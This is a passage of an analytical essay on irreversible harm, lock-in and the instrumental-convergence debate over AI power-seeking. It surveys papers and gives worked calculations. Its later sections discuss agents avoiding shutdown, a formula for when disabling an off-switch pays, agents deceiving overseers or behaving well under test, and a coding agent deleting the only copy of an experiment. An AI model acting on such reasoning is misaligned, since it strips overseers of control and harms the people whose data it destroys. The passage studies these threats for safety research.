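Harm is irreversible in the strict sense if no later action can undo it at an acceptable cost. This includes harm that could be repaired but only at far too great an expense, so whether a harm counts as irreversible depends on who would pay for the repair. For example, a national government can afford to rebuild an archive that a village could not.

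Writers often group decisions that are hard to reverse with those that are impossible to reverse. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define irreversible decisions by their "large expected cost of reversal", and their examples include military force, binding court rulings and large financial sales. This definition covers both a ruling that an appeal court can overturn and a missile strike that kills someone. Shu and Wei want AI systems to have no authority over any of these decisions, but that restriction is much easier to defend for missile strikes than for asset sales.

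*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) does not distinguish repairing a harm from compensating for it. It ranks eleven categories of harm by irreversibility, with environmental harm at the top. Financial harm is at the bottom, partly because insurance and restitution can make up for lost money. But a payment to the family after a fatal accident compensates them without reversing the death. Ranking whole categories also gives the odd result that damage to infrastructure is less reversible than physical or medical harm, although engineers can rebuild a bridge and the medical category includes death.

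Three made-up cases show how the situations come apart:

| Case | Can anyone undo it? | Can money make up for it? | Does it lock anyone in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the only copy of ten years of river temperatures | No; nobody can measure the past again | Partly; a grant can fund new research but not the old record | No; the researchers can choose any method or software from now on |
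| A hospital group builds its purchasing around one company's agents | Yes, but moving the contracts, supplier links and staff routines takes two years | Mostly; if the company overcharges, the loss is money | Yes |
| The group's human buyers forget how to negotiate | Yes, as long as someone can still teach them | Partly; the group can hire outside negotiators | To some extent; going back to human buyers gets harder |

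Deleting the dataset is an irreversible harm, but it does not lock anyone in. If the files had held simulation output, the researchers could undo the loss by running the simulation again, though that would take time and computing power.

Lock-in to the purchasing system need not hurt anyone. If the agents get good prices, the hospitals and their patients benefit. The danger is that the agents' supplier gains bargaining power. If switching would cost €4 million, the supplier can charge up to €4 million more than a rival before the hospitals would save money by leaving. Some lock-ins are useful, such as each country's rule of driving on one side of the road, which makes people safer because nobody can easily choose the other.

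The loss of a skill can become irreversible over time. Buyers who stopped negotiating last year can probably relearn the skill in a few months. But if the last experienced buyer retires without training anyone, the group may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. A severity assessment can therefore become outdated even if the agent does nothing new.

### The value of waiting

In their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversibility should count against an act, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They considered the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Development can't be undone, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it after learning more. This gives preservation an extra value, called option value.

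Suppose an irreversible act will turn out to be worth either +30 or −10, with equal chance. Someone who can first learn which it is will act only in the good case:

Act now: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10

Learn first: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15

The option value is the difference, 5. Acting now still beats never acting, so a decision-maker who compares only those two choices will act now and give up 5 on average.

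The same numbers show how costly reversal relates to impossible reversal. Suppose the owner acts now, finds out quickly, and can pay k to return to zero before any damage occurs. For k up to 10, the act is worth:

0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × k = 15 − k/2

If undoing the action is free, acting now is worth 15, the same as learning first. At k = 4 it is worth 13, and at k = 10 it is worth 10. Raising k above 10 makes no further difference, because accepting the loss of 10 is then better than undoing the action. Harm that is too expensive to undo is therefore equivalent to harm that cannot be undone, which is a good reason to include it in the definition of irreversible harm.

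Compensation only transfers a loss. If an insurer pays a victim 10 for a loss of 10, the insurer bears the loss instead, and the total is still 10. A promise of compensation therefore does not remove the reason to wait, and it may weaken the decision-maker's incentive to wait if someone else pays.

Option value exists only if useful information will arrive and someone will act on it. In the example, acting now is the better choice if delay would shrink the eventual payoff by more than a third. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a hospital postpones an urgent operation. Option value is therefore a reason to keep choices open, which sometimes requires acting.

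Pausing before deleting files may delay an AI agent by a few minutes, during which it could learn something as simple as whether a backup exists. But the option value of waiting often belongs to someone else, such as the files' owner, and an objective that counts only the finished task leaves it out.

### Irreversibility in EU rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter lists several characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic. One is that the risk is difficult or impossible to reverse, meaning that it causes changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort to repair. The option-value calculation similarly treats these two kinds of change together. The Code lists compounding or cascading effects separately, and a risk can be systemic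 under the Code without being irreversible.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the word more narrowly. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

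Irreversibility is therefore required only for disruption to infrastructure. Read literally, this requirement would exclude a three-day national power cut that engineers then fixed, though it could still qualify if it led to a death or serious property damage. The Act gives providers two days to report irreversible disruption and ten to report a death, so its drafters evidently regarded such disruption as urgent. Neither text treats lock-in as a separate measure of severity, so a public service's inability to leave its supplier would have to qualify on other grounds.

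### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put reversibility into a formula. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money lost in a default and the amount at risk. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

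Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach, which they call blast radius, is how much an action can affect, such as the number of accounts or records. The other two factors are:

Probability = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here h is the chance of a harmful action at each step, and T is the number of steps before a person checks. Recoverability, ψ (psi), is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once someone has noticed. Irreversible harm has a ψ of 0, so its full magnitude counts.

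In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, each session has 12 steps where the agent could do harm. The chance of a financially harmful action is normally 0.4% per step, or 4.7% per session. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives 9.2% for 24 steps, which is slightly less than double. If an attacker manipulates the agent, the chance rises to 18% per step, or 91% per session. Recoverability also falls from 85% to 25%, and reach grows by a factor of 2.5. For a harm of the same basic magnitude, an attack therefore multiplies expected harm by about 240.

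Because the three factors get worse together, an institution that averages each one separately and multiplies the averages will underestimate the harm. In the simulation, this shortcut gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

### When only prevention is enough

Nagaraj and Lee then ask which of three kinds of control can keep rare losses within a limit. Review detects and blocks harmful actions. Rollback and similar measures repair damage or limit its reach. Prevention removes the agent's ability to take harmful actions, for example by denying it a permission.

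Their limit is an average loss of $2,500 across the worst 1% of sessions. The irreversible harm is an external payment that nobody can recall, worth at least $50,000. In the worst scenario they allow for, it happens in about 0.594% of sessions, so these payments make up 59.4% of the worst 1%:

Average loss in the worst 1% ≥ $50,000 × 0.594 = $29,700

The simulated average is even higher, about $148,000, because most of the payments are well above the minimum. In this model, spending more on review or rollback reduces other losses but not these payments, so the institution cannot meet its limit without prevention. The cheapest acceptable design prevents about 99% of the irreversible payments, even though prevention costs more per unit than the other controls.

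The result depends on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say the assumption has to be defended for each system. If reviewers can block a share q of the payments, the loss shrinks to 1 − q of its original size, and review can partly replace prevention. To reduce the loss from $148,000 to $2,500, reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of the payments.

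The assumption doesn't hold in the monograph's own earlier simulation, where review can stop irreversible payments and blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. If it blocked 90% of all such payments, the average loss in the worst 1% would still be about $14,800. Prevention would still be necessary, but because of the chosen numbers rather than as a matter of principle. Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their parameters are illustrative, and they did not estimate any of them from a real deployment.

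The disagreement between review and prevention is partly about labels. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate authorisation process for irreversible payments, outside the agent's control, as prevention, while many companies would call it human review. Under either label, the control works because it comes before the payment, whereas a reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop it.

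Nagaraj and Lee also argue that agents can have no equivalent of bank capital, the money a bank holds to absorb losses, because no reserve can compensate for an irreversible harm. Their payment example illustrates this poorly, because a company with enough money can reimburse the customer even though nobody can recall the payment. The argument is stronger for a leaked medical record or the deleted river temperatures, where money cannot restore what the victims lost.

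### The loss floor of a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee also calculate the losses from a fleet whose agents can all fail at once because they run on the same model. In their example, each agent causes an average everyday loss of 0.15 units. In 3% of periods, a flaw in the shared model adds one unit to the loss from every agent. The expected loss per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.18 units.

To see what happens in bad times, they average the losses over the worst 5% of periods. In a large fleet, all the periods with the flaw fall into this group and make up three fifths of it:

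Average loss in the worst 5% = 0.15 + (0.03/0.05) × 1 = 0.75

Adding more agents cannot lower this floor. With 2,048 agents, the simulated average over the worst 5% is still 0.752. Without the shared flaw, that average would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

For irreversible harm, the example assumes that an agent exposed to the flaw has a 50% chance of causing one unit of damage when the flaw strikes and a 1% chance when it doesn't. If every agent is exposed, the floor is 0.304. Either preventing half of the extra damage or exposing only half of the agents lowers it to 0.157. Review has no effect, but only because Nagaraj and Lee again assume that it acts too late.

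Agents that can message each other make exposure harder to control, because a compromised agent may persuade others to act. If each exposed agent exposes an average of 0.5 others, an initial 1% of the fleet grows to about 2%. If the average is above one, the exposed share ends up above a fixed minimum, no matter how small it starts. In that case, operators also have to limit which agents can message which others. Using several different models may not protect the fleet, since a false but plausible request could persuade all of them.

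### Rollback and its limits

Developers can make some agent errors reversible by saving earlier states. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents working on long engineering tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, meaning the text the model can see. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, and the system restores the files and context from that point. The agent also keeps a summary of what it tried, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

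Restoring both the agent's files and its context matters. If only the files were restored, the agent would think its undone changes were still in place, and if only the context were restored, it would not know what it had already changed.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on, restarted with notes, or had a second model check each action for safety. With GPT-5.4, agents with the safety check did markedly worse than agents that carried on. But the comparison measured only task success and progress, so it does not show whether the check prevented any damage.

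Rewinding restores only the workspace files and the agent's context. It cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. The system can bring back the river temperatures if the agent deletes them from its workspace, but not if the agent deletes them from a university server, and it cannot take back confidential data the agent has emailed to a stranger. Rewinding does not repeat the steps before the chosen point, because the system restores their results from a log. But if the agent sent the email after that point, it may send it again when it resumes work.

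The decision to rewind also depends on the task, since an agent rewinds when it thinks it can't make further progress on it. An agent that destroyed somebody's data and then passed its tests, as happened in some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, would have no reason to rewind. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a saved copy raises the chance of repair, but recoverability stays at zero if nobody notices the damage before the copy expires. Operators who want rollback to reduce harm to others would need a separate trigger for it.

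### How adoption leads to lock-in

Rollback can restore a file, but it doesn't help a hospital group leave a supplier its purchasing depends on. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur described how such dependence can arise without anyone planning it. A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. Agents could have this property if suppliers connect their catalogues to the most popular system, or if its developer uses data from more customers to improve it.

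Suppose customers choose one after another between two agent systems. System A is worth 10 to its first customer and 1 more for each earlier customer. System B is worth 4 to its first customer and 3 more for each earlier customer.

| Earlier customers | Value of A if they all chose A | Value of B if they all chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 34 |

The first customer chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B still has no customers and is worth only 4. After ten customers, A is worth 20 to the next one, who would have got 34 if everyone had chosen B. Each choice was reasonable when the customer made it. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first customer to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 16 to be the first to choose it, so, as with compounding harm, it takes less to intervene early.

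Luck in who arrives first can also decide which system wins. In another version of Arthur's model, some customers prefer A, others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each customer values their favourite 4 units more than the other system, and every adoption adds 1 unit to a system's value. Once A leads by five customers, every later customer chooses A, even those who would otherwise prefer B.

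Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but not that the winner is usually inferior. Calling a real lock-in harmful requires showing that the alternative would have been better, which is difficult if nobody developed it. Lock-in can end when customers act together. If all eleven customers moved to B at once, the eleventh would get 34. A large public buyer might be able to organise such a move.

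Shu and Wei apply the same reasoning to tasks within an organisation. A system that handles more tasks becomes better integrated with everything else, so the organisation gives it still more tasks. But agents might also weaken lock-in, because they can rewrite software connections and convert records for a competing product. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, treat path dependence, the way earlier choices constrain later ones, as amplifying harm. They list it separately from the harm itself, which they call "potentially irreversible". A city might sign a 30-year contract for a gas plant to supply a data centre. The contract would lock the city in, but the harm to the climate would come from burning the gas. If the plant ran on clean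 power, the city would be just as locked in without that harm.

### Lock-in of beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies the idea to beliefs. It defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback between people and language models. Models learn from what people write, people read what the models produce, and later models learn from those people. In the paper's mathematical model, the main causes are this feedback and people's excessive trust in the language models' answers.

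A simpler calculation shows how they work together. Suppose everyone is 60% confident in a false claim, so their odds are 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing repeats the claim with the same confidence, and they mistake this for independent evidence. Their odds are then multiplied by 1.5, and the next model learns from their increased confidence:

| Rounds of feedback | Odds in favour of the false claim | Confidence |
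|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 4 | 657 to 1 | 99.8% |

No new evidence about the claim has appeared, so people who recognised the answers as an echo of their own views would have stayed at 60%. Evidence that favoured the truth by 3 to 1 would have lowered people's confidence in the false claim to 33% at the start, but after four rounds it leaves their confidence above 99%.

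The arithmetic would be the same for a true claim, and a society that became very confident of something true would usually be better off. The paper's definition of lock-in excludes such cases by requiring the belief to be false, so evidence that beliefs are becoming more uniform is not enough to establish lock-in in this harmful sense.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports simulations in which feedback makes people's knowledge and values less diverse. This loss of diversity appears before lock-in, so it might serve as an early warning. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the paper finds that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support.

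That description seems fair, because a new release can attract different users or prompt existing users to bring different tasks, and either could narrow the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. Researchers also can't tell from the conversations whether people became more confident or more often wrong, or whether they would find it hard to change their minds. A stronger test would randomly choose some users to get the new version later than others and track both groups' beliefs outside the chatbot. Researchers could then show both groups the same contrary evidence and compare how much their beliefs changed.

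## The instrumental-convergence argument

Lock-in can result from many separate choices even if nobody intends it. The instrumental-convergence argument, by contrast, is that a single capable agent would probably have reason to take power over people and keep it, whatever its goal.

### Five premises

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody programmed it to do so. He described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

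In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. He argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones: staying in operation, keeping their final goals intact, thinking better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people can't assume that an intelligent system will have good goals.

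In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) turned the argument into a forecast for the period up to 2070. In this forecast, powerful agents would become affordable, and there would be strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents, which have the goals people want them to have, would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents would seek power over people until humanity had completely lost control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

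Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument moves from a modest claim about what is useful to a much stronger one about what agents will do. He separates three claims, called Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. With a premise about goals and another about training, the argument runs:

- Capable agents will have lasting goals.
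- Resources, continued operation and a few other things would help with a wide range of goals (Goal Realization).
- A wide range of agents will therefore be likely to pursue these things (Goal Pursuit).
- They will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).
- Training will not reliably prevent this.

### Whether goals last

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a system that manages someone's finances or directs air traffic should have desires, since most technology works without them. The instrumental-convergence argument requires goal-directedness rather than desires, but the system must keep pursuing its goal long enough to make acquiring power worthwhile.

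*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the standard reason to expect an AI to keep its goal. A machine that makes paperclips would use its current goal to evaluate a new one, so it would compare how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the current goal will probably lead to more. If the machine makes 10 paperclips a day and has ten days left, keeping its goal yields 100 paperclips, and switching to cakes after the first day yields 10. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which could make others more willing to deal with it.

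Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. If on the first day a machine gives up the goal of making paperclips, it makes none on the second, but by then it no longer has that goal. So it never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says she makes a mistake if she doesn't press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get it.

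This disagreement depends largely on how an agent evaluates the future. If V₁ is its goal on day 1, V₂ its goal on day 2, and s₁ and s₂ are the states of the world on those days, it could use either of two totals:

Judged by the first day's goal: V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂) + …

Judged by each day's own goal: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

An agent that maximises the first total has a reason to keep its goal, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent that maximises the second would do best to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current goal.

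Southan accepted in the discussion that AI systems might plausibly be built to preserve their goals for other reasons. The timing objection therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent will keep its goal, but it does little to weaken the prediction that commercial agents will. A company that sells an agent for a month-long project needs it to serve the same goal throughout. Whether developers can achieve this is an empirical question. In Menon and colleagues' trading tests, some models that took over from an agent that had drifted from its goal kept pursuing the wrong one.

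### What helps with most goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the argument. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Suppose an agent with €100 can fund project A or project B, while one with €200 can fund A, B or C. Whatever its goal, the richer agent can do at least as well as the poorer one because it can still choose A or B, and it does better if it prefers C.

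Tarsney proves a general version of the instrumental-convergence argument for agents whose goals are unknown. If one position offers everything another does and something more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to pick the first. If the first position expands what the agent can do in every direction, almost every agent will pick it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

Survival roughly fits the pattern, since a surviving agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, or do something else. The same is true of free information, since an agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely have this form, because taking one option usually means giving up another.

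Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. If it means having more options, it can be a disadvantage, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, a spare battery promotes a delivery robot's goal even when the robot is already 99.999% certain to arrive. But such a small increase would give the robot little reason to take someone else's battery.

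### Shutdown or a hub

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defended the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They take any assignment of rewards to the states of an environment and consider the ways of reshuffling those rewards. If the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of every future open after a second choice, at least as many reshufflings favour the first choice as the second. An agent that is shut down has only one future, because it can never leave that state.

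A small example makes the role of the planning horizon explicit. An agent can shut down at once, which its goal values at r per step from then on. Or it can go to a hub, which pays 0 for one step and then lets it choose one of three outcomes and receive that outcome's reward at every later step. If M is the highest of the three rewards and γ is the discount factor, the two choices are worth:

Shut down: r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

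Go to the hub: 0 + γM + γ²M + … = γM/(1 − γ)

The hub is better when γM exceeds r. Suppose r and the three rewards are all independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a given M, the chance that r is below γM is γM. The highest of three such numbers averages 0.75, so:

Probability that the agent prefers the hub = 0.75γ

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Chance of preferring the hub |
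|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 37.5% |
| 2/3 | 3 steps | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 67.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 74% |

Most goals therefore favour the hub only when γ is above two thirds, which corresponds to an effective horizon longer than three steps. Even for the most far-sighted agents, the share of goals that favour the hub stays below 75%, because shutdown has the highest of the four rewards a quarter of the time. If reaching the three outcomes took ten steps without reward, most goals would favour the hub only when the effective horizon was longer than about 25 steps. A longer horizon increases the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown, especially where the alternative to shutdown takes time to reach.

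Turner and colleagues' main claims about shutdown and resources also concern far-sighted agents. According to Thorstad, their conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown comes from a result for agents that do not discount future rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The numbers in the example depend on drawing all the rewards at random from the same range. If the rewards for the three outcomes ranged from 0 to 0.5, the probability would be 0.375γ, and most goals would favour shutdown at any horizon. If a developer fixed the reward for shutdown at 1, the agent would always shut down. The calculation counts possible goals, which may be very different from the goals developers actually produce.

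Thorstad objects to the counting itself with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose the agent in the small example could go straight to any of 30 such states and did not discount future rewards. The highest of the 33 rewards would then be in Dreamland 91% of the time, so going there would be optimal for most goals.

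Either developers could remove the danger by adding harmless states, or it is a mistake to treat 30 ways of counting sheep as 30 separate chances of a high reward. The second is more plausible, but it also undermines the original result, because the number of outcomes beyond the hub depends on how the modeller divides up the world. A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that a far-sighted agent has a reason to keep running if its objective includes something it can obtain only while running.

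### From useful to pursued

Even if resources would help an agent, it may have good reasons not to pursue them. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to seek it because doing so would take more time than the money is worth to him. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent may have several final goals, and that staying in operation can serve one of them without serving the set as a whole.

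Gallow tests Goal Pursuit directly by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires and working out which choices would be rational for it. In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the rational choice. This is weak evidence against the argument, since resources are mainly useful for later decisions.

Gallow does find that, over a series of decisions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its desires, and to make choices that allow further choices later. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires are random, the first is the best only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait.

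An agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk death. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each round carries a one-in-six risk of death, but if Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. With random desires, Sia will probably play at first, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately and many begin with roulette. Gallow concludes that randomly selected desires do not generally favour survival, resources or self-improvement, though they often favour keeping one's desires.

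Clark replies that an agent must keep operating for as long as its goal takes to achieve, so shutting it down early makes success less likely, no matter how its desires were selected. Clark concedes that this argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so it is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Many goals take too little time for acquiring extra resources to help much. In Gallow's example, an agent only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and acquiring extra resources would delay the delivery. An agent that has to keep a shop supplied with milk for ten years has much more time to make up for that delay, so the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is stronger for long projects.

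Tarsney's defence is also limited, because which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The first position is better for an agent that wants to avoid a particular outcome, while the second is better for one that wants to bring a particular outcome about.

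| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% success | 92% success |
| Achieve one particular outcome | 11% success | 25% success |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. An agent that is easy to please would choose to rule something out, while one that is hard to please would choose to favour something. Predicting what real agents will choose therefore requires some information about their goals.

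### How much power

Thorstad illustrates the difference between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money to some degree, few commit robbery for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that AI agents would disempower humanity has to show that they would differ from people in this respect.

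Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from the usefulness of money. But the comparison with people is less reassuring than it seems, since Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is that he values other people. An agent whose objective leaves out other people's losses has no such reason to refrain, as in the earlier example where the agent changed its environment regardless of the harm to others. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers can give agents goals that take those losses into account.

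Whether an agent benefits from seeking power also depends on what it could lose by trying. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to what it could achieve with complete control and 0 to the result of a failed attempt. If it can expect 0.3 without trying, it gains on average from any attempt with more than a 30% chance of success. If it can expect 0.95, it needs more than a 95% chance.

Tarsney makes a similar point without these numbers. He defines complete power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected value, this is at least as good as any other position, and nearly complete power is nearly as good. His results are therefore more predictive if a superhuman agent could gain such power, and less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to gain it and seeking it is risky.

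One agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping someone else suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Power does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others.

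Philosophers still dispute the argument. Svarc argues that Cappelen and co-authors have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, and that instrumental convergence suggests these systems will seek power and self-preservation.

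Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not have to be probable to matter. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad's objections show that leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they do not show that the risk is negligible.

### What training can prevent

Thorstad considers two ways training could leave an agent with a dangerous goal. One is a reward that omits something important. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gives the example of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to test treatments faster. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works during training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when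 keys were plentiful it went on collecting them and ignored the chests.

These failures are real, but Thorstad thinks they fall far short of what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and notes that many examples involve very simple systems. Language models also understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

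This reply shows that models can recognise an obviously bad plan when someone describes it, and makes the most literal versions of Russell's example less plausible. It is weaker evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a long task. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the coding agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free up disk space, though it could probably have explained in a conversation why that was wrong.

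Thorstad also argues that facts about most possible goals don't show which goals trained agents are likely to have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Similarly, even if most mathematically possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that a developer trying to prevent shutdown avoidance is likely to produce an agent with such a goal.

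Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar (2023) partly address this gap in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. As Clark explains, they consider only goals that are compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Limiting the goals in this way is closer to how developers make AI systems than choosing at random among all goals. But their argument is mathematical, not experimental, and it assumes that the agent learns a goal compatible with its training.

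Developers can also try to remove the incentive by giving agents a goal that includes letting people stop them. Cappelen and co-authors call the track record of alignment techniques "uninspiring", while Thorstad expects more capable systems trained in more varied environments to misgeneralise less. Neither past failures nor greater capability shows whether training will work for agents with much better opportunities to gain power.

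### A proposed rule for long-term planners

If training may fail, regulators could restrict the kind of agent that companies build. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition covers systems trained by reinforcement learning as well as other planners.

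People can withhold reward from an agent or stop it from pursuing its goal. The concern is that this gives the agent an incentive to deceive them or remove their control, if it is capable enough and has the opportunity.

A simple calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it is running, and after each step people shut it down with probability p. It could instead spend one step, earning nothing, on making shutdown impossible. The options are worth:

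Leave the switch alone: 1/(1 − (1 − p)γ)

Disable the switch: γ/(1 − γ)

Disabling the switch is worth more when:

Effective horizon > 1 + 1/√p

Removing a 1% chance of shutdown per step is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is longer than 11 steps. If the chance is 0.01%, the horizon must be longer than 101 steps. As with other changes to the environment, a longer horizon makes smaller threats to the agent's reward worth removing. The calculation assumes that the objective assigns no value to shutdown and ignores people's reasons for it.

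Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can identify dangerous agents of this kind. If a test gives a highly capable agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it has a real one. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

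A ban based on design would not rely on tests that an agent could manipulate, but regulators would have to decide what counts as a long horizon and as sufficient capability. This is especially hard for agents based on language models, because the discount factor is a poor guide to their planning horizon. A ban would also rule out useful systems. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a long-horizon recommender with the right penalty served its users' original tastes best.

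## The sociotechnical argument

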